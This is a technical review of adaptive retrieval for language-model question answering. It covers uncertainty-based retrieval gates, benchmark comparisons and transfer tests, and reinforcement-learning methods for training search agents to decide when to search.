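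Longer answers may need several facts, some of which the model can't be seen to need until it is writing. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for this case called FLARE. After a first search based on the question, the model drafts its next sentence without looking at any documents. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least a threshold θ, the sentence stays. Otherwise the system searches again and the model rewrites the sentence using the new documents. At θ = 0 the system never searches again, and at θ = 1 it searches for every sentence.

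The draft also supplies the search query, which is risky if the draft is wrong. In the FLARE paper's example, the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. A search for the whole sentence might return pages about the wrong university. FLARE removes the low-probability words from the query or has a model turn them into a question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of two-step questions, removing these words raised accuracy from 48.8% to 51.0%.

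Jiang and colleagues also varied θ to see how much searching was worthwhile. Accuracy on the two-step questions stopped improving once the system searched for more than 60% of sentences. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning, accuracy fell once the system searched for more than half. They suggest searching for 40% to 80% of sentences, but they tested only a few tasks and one GPT-3.5 model.

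FLARE treats a low-probability "that" like a low-probability "Idaho". Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, tried to separate the two by multiplying each token's entropy by two other quantities:

Sᵢ = Hᵢ × aᵢ × sᵢ

Here aᵢ is the largest attention weight that any later token gives to token i. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the model's processing of a later one. The last factor, sᵢ, is 0 for very common words such as "the" and "be", and 1 for all others. If the largest attention weight on the uncertain "Idaho" in the first draft is 0.5, its score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1. In the second draft, "That", "would" and "be" all score 0 because they are common words, so uncertainty about them no longer triggers a search. If any score exceeds a threshold, the system cuts the draft at that token and builds a query from the earlier words that received the most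 attention from it. The model then continues from the cut with the retrieved documents in its prompt. Uncertainty between synonyms such as "film" and "movie" can still cause needless searches, because these words are not common enough for the filter to remove.

FLARE and DRAGIN need no training on labelled questions, so they can't learn the quirks of a question set the way a classifier can. But their thresholds must still suit the model and the task. Names and dates tend to have lower probabilities than ordinary prose, so a threshold that works for essays might trigger a search on nearly every sentence of a biography.

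### Comparing several answers

A gate can also compare several answers instead of measuring the token probabilities of one. A simple version samples repeatedly with the same prompt, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *Retrieve Only When It Needs* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tries to expose such errors by changing the language or the model. Its system, Rowen, rewrites the question in six ways, translates each version into Chinese, and has ChatGPT answer all twelve. ChatGPT then judges whether each English answer means the same as its Chinese counterpart, and the agreement score is the share of pairs that match. A second check compares ChatGPT's English answers with those of Alibaba's Qwen-Max. Rowen can use either check or a weighted sum of both, and it searches if the result falls below a threshold.

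Rowen measures how stable an answer is, which is only indirect evidence that it is correct. A misconception common in both languages would pass its check. Rowen may also search for something the model could already answer, because the model knows a fact about a minor American politician in English but not in Chinese, or because the translation garbles a name. Once it starts searching, it tends to search a lot, because it writes queries for every version of the question. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested it on six question sets and found that the average for each set was between about 7 and 9.5 searches per question.

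### Training the model to ask, and looking inside it

Asai, Wu and colleagues (*Self-RAG*, 2023) trained a language model to signal when it should search. They added special tokens to its vocabulary, including ones the model uses to request retrieval, decline it, or continue with what it has. The model uses other tokens to grade whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the generated text, and whether the response is useful.

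The labels came from GPT-4. The researchers gave it instructions and responses and asked whether web documents would help produce a better response. They collected 4,000 to 20,000 judgments for each type of token and used them to train a second model, the critic, to imitate GPT-4. The critic then inserted the special tokens into 150,000 training examples, and the final model learned to produce these tokens along with ordinary text.

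When the final model runs, the gate divides the probability of the search token by the total probability of the three retrieval tokens. If the probabilities are 0.15 for searching, 0.40 for not searching and 0.05 for continuing, the share for searching is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. Asai and colleagues set the threshold at 0.2 for most tasks, so the system would search here even though the token for not searching is the most likely. After a search, the model writes a separate continuation for each passage, and the grading tokens help select the best one.

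This training never tests what the final model can answer. GPT-4 would judge a question the same way whether that model had memorised the fact or never encountered it. The retrieval token therefore predicts whether a request looks as if it needs documents. This helps distinguish a factual question from a request for a personal essay, but it is much less useful for distinguishing a fact the model knows from one it doesn't.

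*SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) returns to measuring agreement among samples, but uses the model's internal activations. It generates 20 continuations of the same prompt and records the middle-layer activations at the final token of each as a vector, or long list of numbers. If the vectors point in similar directions, the samples agree, even if their wording differs.

To reduce 20 vectors to one score, SeaKR computes the similarity of every pair, arranges the results in a grid called a Gram matrix, and takes its determinant. With two vectors of length 1 and cosine similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c². It is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular, so a higher value means more disagreement. SeaKR adjusts the matrix before taking the determinant to keep the calculation stable. The scores it reports are negative, and are apparently logarithms. SeaKR searches if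 the score is above −6.

In one example, the model had to say whether Alejandro Jodorowsky or Philip Saville lived longer. It drafted the wrong birth date for Jodorowsky, 7 July 1929, with a score of −4.4, and SeaKR searched. The system then put each of the top three passages in the prompt in turn and kept the one that lowered the score most. The top-ranked passage was an interview about an unfinished film, which left the score at −4.37. The second gave the correct date, 17 February 1929, and lowered the score to −4.91.

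This selection of passages contributed more to answer quality than the gate did. On 500 questions from each of three sets, Yao and colleagues found that searching at every step instead of using the gate lowered answer quality by 0.3 to 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, while always taking the search engine's first passage lowered it by 1.1 to 2.8 points. They had also tuned the threshold with Llama 2 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and used the same threshold everywhere else. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran SeaKR with Llama 3.1, its gate triggered a search on every question in all three single-step sets. The threshold may not have suited the newer model.

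A probe is a cheaper way to use activations. The model reads the question once, and the probe converts the activation vector h at the last token into a probability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training fits the weights w and the constant b to a list of questions, each labeled by whether the model answered it correctly without retrieval. The same design could predict the benefit of retrieval if the labels recorded that instead.

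Activations also encode a question's topic, style and length, and a probe can learn any of these features that help predict its labels. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 correctly answered 63.6% of TriviaQA questions and 10.6% of MuSiQue questions without retrieval. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of both learns only to tell the two sets apart. It would give every TriviaQA question a score of 0.636 and every MuSiQue question 0.106. Its calibration would be perfect and its AUROC on the mixture would be 0.78, but its AUROC within either set would be 0.5, because every question in a set gets the same score. Any gate trained on a mixture of question sets can learn this shortcut, and an evaluation on the same mixture will not reveal it.

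### Requirements and running costs

The table lists what each gate requires. The ranges in the last column are average numbers of model calls per question, including the calls that produce the answer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured these averages with Llama 3.1 on six question sets. The other entries in that column follow from the gates' designs.

| Gate | Preparation | Access to the model | Model calls per question |
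|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity threshold | Page views; questions answered with and without retrieval | Text only | 1 |
| Adaptive-RAG | Questions answered with all three strategies | Text only | 1.5–5.2 |
| SKR with nearest neighbours | Questions answered with and without retrieval | Text only | 1 |
| Mean or maximum entropy | Questions marked right or wrong | Token probabilities | 1.2–2.0 |
| FLARE | Tuned threshold | Token probabilities | 2.1–5.1 |
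| DRAGIN | Tuned threshold | Token probabilities and attention weights | 4.1–6.3 |
| Rowen | Tuned threshold | Text only | 29–80 |
| Self-RAG | GPT-4's judgments; 150,000 training examples | Fine-tuning | 1, plus 1 per passage |
| SeaKR | Tuned threshold | Activations | 20 samples per decision |
| Probe | Questions marked right or wrong | Activations | 1–2 |

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its activations and attention weights private, which limits DRAGIN, SeaKR and probes to models that an engineer can run directly. Popularity thresholds, SKR and Rowen work with any model.

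Whether extra calls are affordable depends on the model and the search engine. At the late-2026 prices given earlier, 20 extra short answers from Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost less than a dollar per thousand questions, while a thousand web searches cost about $10. An agreement check could therefore pay for itself by avoiding fewer than one search in ten. With Claude Fable 5.2, the same check would cost about $56 per thousand questions, so searching every time would be cheaper. The delay is easier to reduce than the cost, because a system can generate the samples in parallel. Yao and colleagues report that SeaKR's 20 samples take roughly as long to generate as one.

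## Comparing retrieval gates and moving them to new question sets

Researchers who propose a retrieval gate usually test it with their own choice of model, search engine and questions, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. In January 2025, Moskvoretskii and colleagues released a comparison of 35 methods under the same conditions. Eight were published systems, including Adaptive-RAG, FLARE, DRAGIN, Rowen and SeaKR. The other 27 were simple gates that searched at most once per question, and nearly all used a single uncertainty score, such as mean entropy.

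Every method used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a keyword search of Wikipedia. The researchers tested each method on 500 questions from each of six sets. Questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD (whose questions people wrote from Wikipedia passages) mostly need one fact, while those in 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue need several. The researchers measured accuracy, self-knowledge and efficiency separately. The table shows accuracy, the percentage of answers that contained the reference answer. "Perfect self-knowledge" is a hypothetical gate that searches only when the closed-book answer is wrong.

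| Question set | Never search | Always search | Best simple gate | Best published system | Perfect self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 49.6 | 60.8 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.8 | 29.8 | 36.0 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 66.2 | 66.6 | 73.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 45.6 | 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 43.8 | 46.0 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 14.0 | 16.4 |

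Always searching raised accuracy on SQuAD from 17.6% to 31.2% but lowered it on TriviaQA from 63.6% to 61.0%. Comparing these figures with the accuracy under perfect self-knowledge shows how often searching changed whether an answer was right. On SQuAD, searching corrected a wrong answer on 18.4% of questions and made a right answer wrong on 4.8%. On TriviaQA, the figures were 10.0% and 12.6%. Across the six sets, searching changed whether the answer was right on only 12% to 31% of questions.

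The simple gates did little better than a fixed policy of always searching or never searching, whichever scored higher. Even the best of the 27 gates, chosen separately for each question set using its test results, beat that policy by at most 2.6 points, and on MuSiQue it scored slightly lower. With 500 questions, most of these scores have a standard error of about two points, although some of the error cancels when two gates are compared on the same questions.

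The published systems did better on multi-step questions, probably because they can search several times. IRCoT alternates between reasoning and searching and has no self-knowledge gate. It scored 45.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA, close to DRAGIN's 45.6%, and had the highest score on HotpotQA. On single-step questions, the simple gates roughly matched or beat the published systems while making far fewer model calls than most of them. Computing all 27 uncertainty scores took less than an hour on a GPU, while running DRAGIN took 18 hours.

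### Good answers with poor self-knowledge

DRAGIN had the best accuracy on TriviaQA, 66.6%, though it beat the best simple gate by only two questions out of 500. Its score was barely better than guessing at predicting whether the closed-book answer was right (AUROC 0.52). DRAGIN searched about twice per question, wrote its own queries and used its own prompts, all of which can improve answers without any self-knowledge.

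SeaKR's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.78, the highest in the comparison, but this made no difference because its gate searched on every question. On 2WikiMultihopQA its AUROC was 0.37, worse than guessing. Adaptive-RAG scored 0.71 on 2WikiMultihopQA but only 0.49 on TriviaQA. Mean entropy was steadier, ranging from 0.62 to 0.74 across all six question sets.

Across methods, the rank correlation between answer accuracy and AUROC was −0.02 after the researchers adjusted for differences between question sets. Among the 27 simple gates, it was 0.65. Because these gates share a prompt and search procedure, the higher correlation suggests that better self-knowledge leads to better answers when the rest of the system stays the same. But the relationship is loose. EigValLaplacian, a measure of disagreement among sampled answers, ranked first of the 27 for answer accuracy and fifteenth for AUROC.

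Some of the rankings also depend on how the researchers turned scores into decisions. They fitted five kinds of classifier to each score and reported the best. A hybrid gate that combined all the scores had an average accuracy rank of 11 with its best classifier, but 26 when they averaged over all five classifiers.

### Newer models

Llama 3.1 dates from July 2024, and much stronger models have since appeared. The closest replication is *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, which in July 2026 used 500 questions from each of the same six sets. It tested three models that a gateway service listed as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. The models searched small collections of passages instead of all of Wikipedia. Its main measure was F1, which scores the overlap in words between an answer and the reference on a scale from 0 to 1.

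Always searching still affected SQuAD and TriviaQA scores differently. It raised the three models' SQuAD scores by 0.16 to 0.24. On TriviaQA, it slightly lowered Gemini's and Claude's scores and left GPT-5.5's almost unchanged.

Each model gave a draft answer and a confidence score, and the gate triggered a search if the score was below a threshold. The gate averaged 0.483, compared with 0.467 for always searching, but much of that gain can't have come from choosing when to search. With GPT-5.5, the gate searched on 98.5% of questions and still gained 0.016, the same as the average for all three models. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it searched on every GPT-5.5 question and gained 0.015. Differences in prompting or random variation between runs are more likely causes.

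Gemini provides better evidence of useful self-knowledge. The researchers replayed its gate's decisions using answers they had already collected with and without retrieval. The gate scored 0.500 while searching on 62.6% of questions, about the same score as always searching. Searching on a random selection of the same share of each question set would have scored about 0.484. The gate avoided over a third of searches with little or no loss of accuracy. However, across the three models, the system used 28% more tokens than always searching because it asked for a draft and a confidence level.

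The same threshold led to different search rates in different models. At a threshold of 1.0, which requires a search unless the model states complete certainty, GPT-5.5 searched on almost every question and Gemini on less than two thirds of them. A single threshold worked better across different questions within one model. Gemini searched on 19% of TriviaQA questions and 85% of MuSiQue questions without refitting.

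### Fitting a gate on one set and using it on another

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also fitted each simple gate on one question set, tested it on each of the others, and compared it with a gate fitted on the test set's own training questions. Answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4% of its original value and occasionally rose. *Self-knowledge accuracy*, the share of questions that a gate correctly classifies as known or unknown, also often changed little, but it never improved, and its worst losses were much larger, approaching 40%. The number of searches changed most and usually rose.

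Moving most simple gates to a new question set tests the threshold rather than the score. The mean entropy of a draft answer, for example, doesn't depend on which questions were used to set the threshold. If the gate is a single cut-off, reusing it on new questions can't change the AUROC there, only the point at which the system starts searching. A trained score, such as a probe's, could also become worse at ranking the questions.

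The table shows the results for mean entropy. The last column gives the average for five gates, one from each of the other question sets, calculated from the percentage changes the researchers report.

| Test set | Always search | Gate fitted on this set | Its call rate | Gates fitted on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 49.6 | 49.8 | 88% | 49.6 |
| SQuAD | 31.2 | 31.4 | 95% | 31.0 |
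| TriviaQA | 61.0 | 65.0 | 30% | 62.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 37.4 | 37.8 | 93% | 38.1 |
| HotpotQA | 41.0 | 41.0 | 99% | 40.3 |
| MuSiQue | 10.0 | 10.0 | 100% | 10.7 |

The losses may be small because a gate's errors about what the model knows don't reduce answer accuracy when the extra retrieval is harmless. Suppose a gate learns on MuSiQue to search every time and is then used on TriviaQA. It misclassifies every question the model could have answered alone, so its self-knowledge accuracy is 36%, half the 72% of a mean-entropy gate fitted on TriviaQA. Answer accuracy falls only from 65% to 61%, because retrieving documents doesn't change whether most answers are correct.

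On five of the six sets, there was little useful self-knowledge to lose in the transfer. Mean-entropy gates fitted on those sets already searched on at least 88% of questions and scored within half a point of always searching. Only on TriviaQA could searching increase greatly, and there the transferred gates lost 2.6 of the 4 points that the original gate had gained over always searching. The average relative change over the six sets was +0.06%, but only because a gain of 0.7 points on MuSiQue counts as 7%. In percentage points, accuracy fell by about 0.5 on average.

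Averages can also hide a gate that doesn't search when it should. The gate based on P(True), the model's own estimate that its answer is right, learned never to search on TriviaQA and to search almost always on the other sets. If the gates had kept this behavior on new question sets, the average loss would have been 8.7% on SQuAD, 6.0% on HotpotQA and 4.1% on TriviaQA. The reported losses were 8.0%, 5.1% and 3.8%. Almost all of the SQuAD loss would then come from the gate fitted on TriviaQA, which would score 17.6% instead of 31.2%, while the other four gates would lose nothing.

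A better test would keep the questions and the gate fixed and vary only the documents. Because the gate runs before any documents are retrieved, its self-knowledge would be the same each time. If harmless retrieval was hiding the loss, accuracy should fall further as the documents become more misleading. *URAG* (2026) suggests a suitable case, a set of coding tasks on which the same Llama model scored 88% without retrieval, 86% with a retrieval method called Fusion and 28% with one called FiD. A gate that triggered retrieval too often on these tasks would lower accuracy only slightly with Fusion but much more with FiD.

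Outdated documents would also work. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) defines a measure of how often a genuine but outdated document turns a correct closed-book answer into a wrong one. Medical exam questions might be less revealing. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found that retrieval gave two 4-billion-parameter models no significant gain, so a gate that always searched would score about the same as one that never did.

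A transfer test should also include a random gate with the same call rate on the new questions. If the transferred gate does no better than the random one, its score affected only how many searches were made and didn't help select the questions that needed them.

There is less evidence about more elaborate gates. In *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained a policy that decides after each step of a model's reasoning whether to search. They also tested how well one part of the system, the classifier that divides the reasoning into steps, transfers to other question sets. They trained the classifier on Natural Questions, where it scored 94.2 out of 100 for matching boundaries marked by people. It scored 91.2 to 92.7 on MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. That test used only 15 questions from each set, and the policy could still search after the wrong steps even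 if the classifier finds the steps reliably.

### Gates based on the question's features

A gate that doesn't use the model's uncertainty might be easier to move to new question sets. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 features in seven groups, using the same six sets and the same Llama model. The features included the page views of the people and things in a question, their number of links in a database of facts, how often their names occur in a large text collection, and the type of question, such as a comparison or a count. One group rated how well the model knew each person or thing, but these ratings could be computed in advance. Another group measured the relevance of retrieved passages, which requires searching first, so it can't save a search.

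These gates needed only one model call per question and were about as accurate as the uncertainty gates, although they usually searched somewhat more. Combining the two kinds of feature didn't help, apparently because they carry much of the same information. For example, obscure people tend to have few page views, and questions about them tend to make the model uncertain.

Matching the uncertainty gates is a weak test, however. None of the seven groups beat the better of always searching and never searching by more than one point on any set. The gate based on name frequency searched on 4% of TriviaQA questions and 96% of Natural Questions. It seems to have learned mainly whether searching usually helps on each set. Marina and colleagues report no transfer test, but moving such a gate to a different set would hurt accuracy. If the TriviaQA version searched on a random 4% of HotpotQA questions,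 its accuracy would be about 29%, compared with 41% for always searching.

### Questions from real users

The conference version of the 35-method comparison, published in July 2025, adds a test on 1,659 factual questions that users had put to a commercial system from the company MTS AI. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scored each answer's usefulness as 0, 0.5 or 1. The average score was 0.442 without searching and 0.736 when always searching. The ideal gate scored 0.743, slightly better than always searching, with about half as many searches (48% of questions).

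None of the six gates they tested came close to that saving. EigValLaplacian searched on 99% of questions and scored 0.735. Lexical similarity, which also compares sampled answers, searched on 1% and scored 0.443. Their AUROCs were 0.49 and 0.52, so neither could have made a good gate at any threshold. Mean entropy had the highest AUROC, 0.65. It searched on 42% of questions and scored 0.601, while a random gate that searched as often would have scored about 0.57. The researchers conclude that gates can reduce searches without much loss of quality, but the gates that scored close to always searching saved only 1% to 9% of searches.

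### Facts that have changed

A model can be uncertain because it lacks a fact or because it has learned several competing versions of it. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, July 2026) proposes telling these cases apart, so that the system would search when the fact is missing and let the model reason for longer when versions compete. Its examples are the head coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small English football club that may hardly appear in the training text, and the head coach of Chelsea, since the text names several people in that job from different years.

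They plan to train two probes on the model's activations, one to estimate how often a fact occurs in the training text and the other to estimate how evenly its occurrences are divided among competing versions. Their preliminary results don't yet test this idea, because they used two existing uncertainty scores to decide when Llama 2 should search on Natural Questions. These gates beat always searching by 3.3 and 2.1 points, but they used only one question set and a model even older than Llama 3.1, and they didn't test whether the gates transfer to other sets.

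Longer reasoning can help a model identify the most recent coach named in its training text, but not one appointed later. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem by testing six models on 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, company chairs and owners. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters and training cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. Existing measures of uncertainty and correctness, including token entropy, semantic entropy and probes, had average AUROCs of only 0.49 to 0.57 for detecting that a fact had changed since training.

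The models were often confident in outdated answers. An entropy threshold missed 55% of the answers that had been correct during training but named a former office-holder or owner. The models gave 31% of these outdated answers with more confidence than the median correct answer. A gate using that threshold would have skipped the search on more than half of these questions, although the model had no other way to learn the new name.

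A probe trained to recognise changed facts reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95 on facts absent from its training data. It had initially benefited from a shortcut, because questions about later years are more likely to involve a change. When Elbadry and colleagues restricted the test to years after each model's cutoff, the AUROC fell by 0.07 on average. They then gave pairs of models identical questions about facts that had changed between the two models' cutoffs. The older model's probe almost always gave the higher score, as it should if it reflects what that model has learned. But the questions mention a year, so a probe that recognised dates after its own model's cutoff could also pass this test. The probe's training facts covered the same four kinds of post and ownership as the test, so the results don't show whether it would recognise an outdated price, law or medical guideline.

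## Letting a search agent decide when to search

A *search agent* is a language model that reasons in text, writes a search query whenever it chooses to, reads the results, and continues until it gives an answer. It has no separate retrieval gate and produces no score for an engineer to calibrate, so its self-knowledge can be judged only from its behaviour. An agent with good self-knowledge would look up the rodeo hall of fame but not the capital of France.

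Engineers often train search agents by reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a question, a program marks the answers, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward R with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (R − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

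Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. On an obscure question, the model searches in two of its four attempts and is right, and guesses in the other two and is wrong. The searching attempts get an advantage of +1 and the guessing attempts −1, so the model becomes more likely to search. On an easy question, all four attempts may be right whether or not the model searched. Every advantage is then 0, so nothing discourages needless searches, and the model can carry over the habit of searching from hard questions to easy ones.

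In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent by rewarding only its final answer. By step 50 it had almost stopped answering without a search, and eventually about half its searches came after it already had enough evidence. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Search-R1, a well-known agent trained this way. It searched on every question in seven sets, although it could have answered 27.6% from memory.

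### Searching too much

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines over-searching as continuing to search when this no longer makes responses more correct. The definition covers questions that have no answer, where the correct response is to decline. Half of the 1,188 test questions are unanswerable. Of these, some ask about the unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some lack context ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could be the country or the American state). The researchers paired the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and content.

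They measure cost in *tokens per correctness*:

TPC = Σ(g + 0.25x + 500s) / C

For each question, the model writes g tokens, reads x tokens and runs s searches. C is the total number of correct responses. A model that reads 200 tokens and writes 100 has a cost of 150. One search that returns 2,000 tokens raises the cost to 1,150.

The weight of 500 is doubtful. Xie and colleagues quote prices of $0.60 per million output tokens and $5 per thousand searches, so one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens. At that search price, a weight of 500 would suit a model that costs $10 per million output tokens. The measure therefore understates the cost of over-searching with a cheaper model.

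The researchers ran nine models from 2024 and 2025 with and without search. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes 3, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by only about 2.5 points on average, and one improved slightly. Search also doubled the cost per correct response, from 382 to 765.

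Most of the benefit came from the first few searches. With no searches, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini responded correctly to 57.4% of all questions. It reached 59.9% with at most one search, 60.9% with at most three and 60.1% with at most nineteen, while the cost rose with each increase in the limit. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the cost per correct response but changed accuracy by only about one percentage point, which could be chance. A version built for long research reports cost over 221 times as much per correct response as GPT-4o-mini without search.

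Six of the models also searched four sources: a current copy of Wikipedia, a 2018 copy, the live web, and a noisy collection of web pages with Wikipedia removed. Accuracy on answerable questions stayed between 70.1% and 72.3%, but each correct response cost 3.6 times as much with the noisy collection as with current Wikipedia. The models apparently compensated for poor results by searching more.

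For correct responses, Xie and colleagues also cut each search history short to find the fewest searches that would have been enough. The six models averaged 0.62 searches per correct response when 0.36 would have been enough. That is about 70% more than necessary, but only about one unnecessary search for every four correct responses.

The researchers then tried four remedies that need no training. Three changed the prompt, and the fourth put documents stating that a question had no answer into the collection.

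| Remedy | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions declined | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Tell the model it may decline | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Show examples of declining | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Ask first whether the question has an answer | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Add ten documents per question | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

The prompts helped, but the models still answered well over a third of the unanswerable questions. The prompts also made them decline or miss some questions they had previously got right. The gains outweighed the losses in this test because half the questions had no answer. If fewer than about 12% of a system's questions were unanswerable, the prompt with examples would lower the total number of correct responses. The added documents did little, perhaps because the search engine ranked them too low.

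### Training on attempts with and without search

Tang and colleagues designed SAAS to train a model to recognise when an answer is already in its weights, which is a different ability from recognising that a question has no answer. For each training question, the current model makes four attempts with search disabled and four with it enabled. The results determine which searches to penalise.

| Correct without search | Correct with search | Label | Penalty |
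|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | Any number | No search needed | 0.05 per search |
| 0 | 1 to 4 | Search needed | 0.05 per search beyond the fewest used in a correct attempt |
| 0 | 0 | Undetermined | None |
| 1 | Any number | Undetermined | None |

The basic reward is the answer's word overlap with the reference, from 0 to 1. The penalty applies only to fully correct answers. Suppose a question needs search, and three correct attempts use two, three and five searches. Their rewards are 1, 0.95 and 0.85. If the question needed no search, their rewards would be 0.9, 0.85 and 0.75.

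Even a penalty of 0.05 can matter, because GRPO rescales it. If four attempts are all correct but two of them make one needless search each, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.95 and 0.95, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. The penalty therefore has a strong effect when all the attempts are right, but little effect when some are right and others wrong.

This partly makes up for a weakness in the labels. If the model answers a question correctly in two of four attempts without search and in all four with search, the question is labeled as needing no search, even though searching doubles the chance of success. Searching still gets a higher average reward (0.95 against 0.5), so the agent has a reason to keep doing it. But when every attempt fails, there is no penalty for searching, so the agent doesn't learn to stop searching on questions it can't answer even with search. The labels for Self-Knowledge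 Guided Retrieval Augmentation have the same gap.

The main danger of penalising searches is that the agent can stop searching before it has learned how, because an untrained agent writes poor queries and uses the results poorly. When Tang and colleagues penalised every search from the start, accuracy fell below that of an agent with no penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. SAAS therefore has two stages. The first rewards only the answer and lasts until accuracy on a validation set stops improving. The second adds the penalties. Searches then fell from about two per question to less than one, while answer quality dipped slightly and recovered.

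Removing the first stage lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%. With labels fixed before training, accuracy was 42.8%. The labels have to change during training because the share of questions the model could answer without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

Tang and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and tested on those two datasets and five others. The table compares SAAS with an agent trained with GRPO on answers alone. Both are based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The last column covers only questions that the SAAS agent could answer from memory and gives the share on which it searched anyway.

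| Test set | Answer reward only: accuracy / searches | SAAS: accuracy / searches | Needless searching by SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73.9% / 2.26 | 74.0% / 0.56 | 29.4% |
| PopQA | 48.0% / 2.40 | 47.4% / 1.01 | 45.8% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 49.2% / 3.86 | 45.9% / 1.18 | 36.9% |
| MuSiQue | 25.3% / 3.63 | 22.6% / 1.30 | 78.0% |
| Bamboogle | 48.8% / 3.10 | 49.6% / 1.02 | 38.1% |
| Natural Questions (in training) | 48.3% / 2.32 | 47.8% / 0.74 | 52.6% |
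| HotpotQA (in training) | 57.6% / 3.02 | 53.6% / 0.96 | 40.7% |

On the five new sets, SAAS made 67% fewer searches and lost 1.1 points of accuracy on average. On the two training sets, it reduced searches by about as much and lost 2.3 points. Two smaller models made 49% and 42% fewer searches on the new sets and lost 0.3 and 0.5 points, respectively.

The savings transferred well to new question sets, but the self-knowledge behind them transferred less evenly. The 7-billion-parameter agent searched needlessly at about the same rate on new and familiar sets (46% and 47%). The rate was higher on new sets for the 3-billion-parameter agent (65% versus 49%) and the 4-billion-parameter agent (50% versus 42%). All seven sets ask for facts from Wikipedia, and the agents used the same search engine throughout, so this is an easy test of transfer and doesn't show how the agents would behave on medical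 or legal questions.

### Other ways to reward answering from memory

IKEA, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a single reward to teach an agent when to search. In Lin and colleagues' version, a correct answer earns 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.2, which shrinks with each search. With a limit of three searches, a correct answer earns 1.2 from memory and 1 after three searches. A wrong answer earns 0.05 if the agent searched and nothing if it didn't, which gives the agent a reason to search when it would otherwise guess wrongly.

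AdaSearch trains the decision to search separately from question answering. The model first learns to answer questions both from memory and with search. It then attempts each training question several times from memory, and the question is labeled as known if at least half the attempts succeed. In the second stage, the model reasons about whether it knows the answer, says yes or no, and earns a reward if that matches the label. In use, it answers from memory if it says yes and searches if it says no. This is similar to a retrieval gate, except that the agent states its decision and reasons in words a person can read.

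Lin and colleagues grade the decision whether to search by its *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of questions answered without searching that the model could answer from memory. *Recall* is the share of questions the model could answer from memory that it answered without searching.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in several ways on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The table gives averages for the same five new sets as before. An answer counts as correct here only if it exactly matches the reference answer, so the accuracy figures aren't comparable with those for SAAS.

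| Training reward | Accuracy | F1 of the search decision |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only (Search-R1) | 37.4% | 0.1 |
| Answer, minus 0.05 per search | 33.0% | 48.0 |
| IKEA | 34.7% | 47.6 |
| AdaSearch | 36.1% | 54.2 |

AdaSearch was 1.3 points less accurate than Search-R1 on these new sets, compared with 4.2 points on the two training sets. With a Llama model of the same size, the gap on the new sets was 1.2 points. Overall, AdaSearch made 34% to 38% fewer searches than Search-R1. A model that never searches has perfect recall, so the F1 scores should be compared with a baseline. A model trained to answer only from memory would have an F1 of about 37 on the new sets. Lin and colleagues list a lower figure because they report its accuracy instead of its F1.

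### Searching too little

The opposite error, *under-searching*, is answering from memory when the model can't answer correctly without searching. It is harder to notice than over-searching because it doesn't add searches. AdaSearch's precision across all seven sets was 45%, so it got more than half of the questions it answered from memory wrong. Choosing at random would have given about 23%, so the agent has some self-knowledge. The fixed penalty per search gave 36%.

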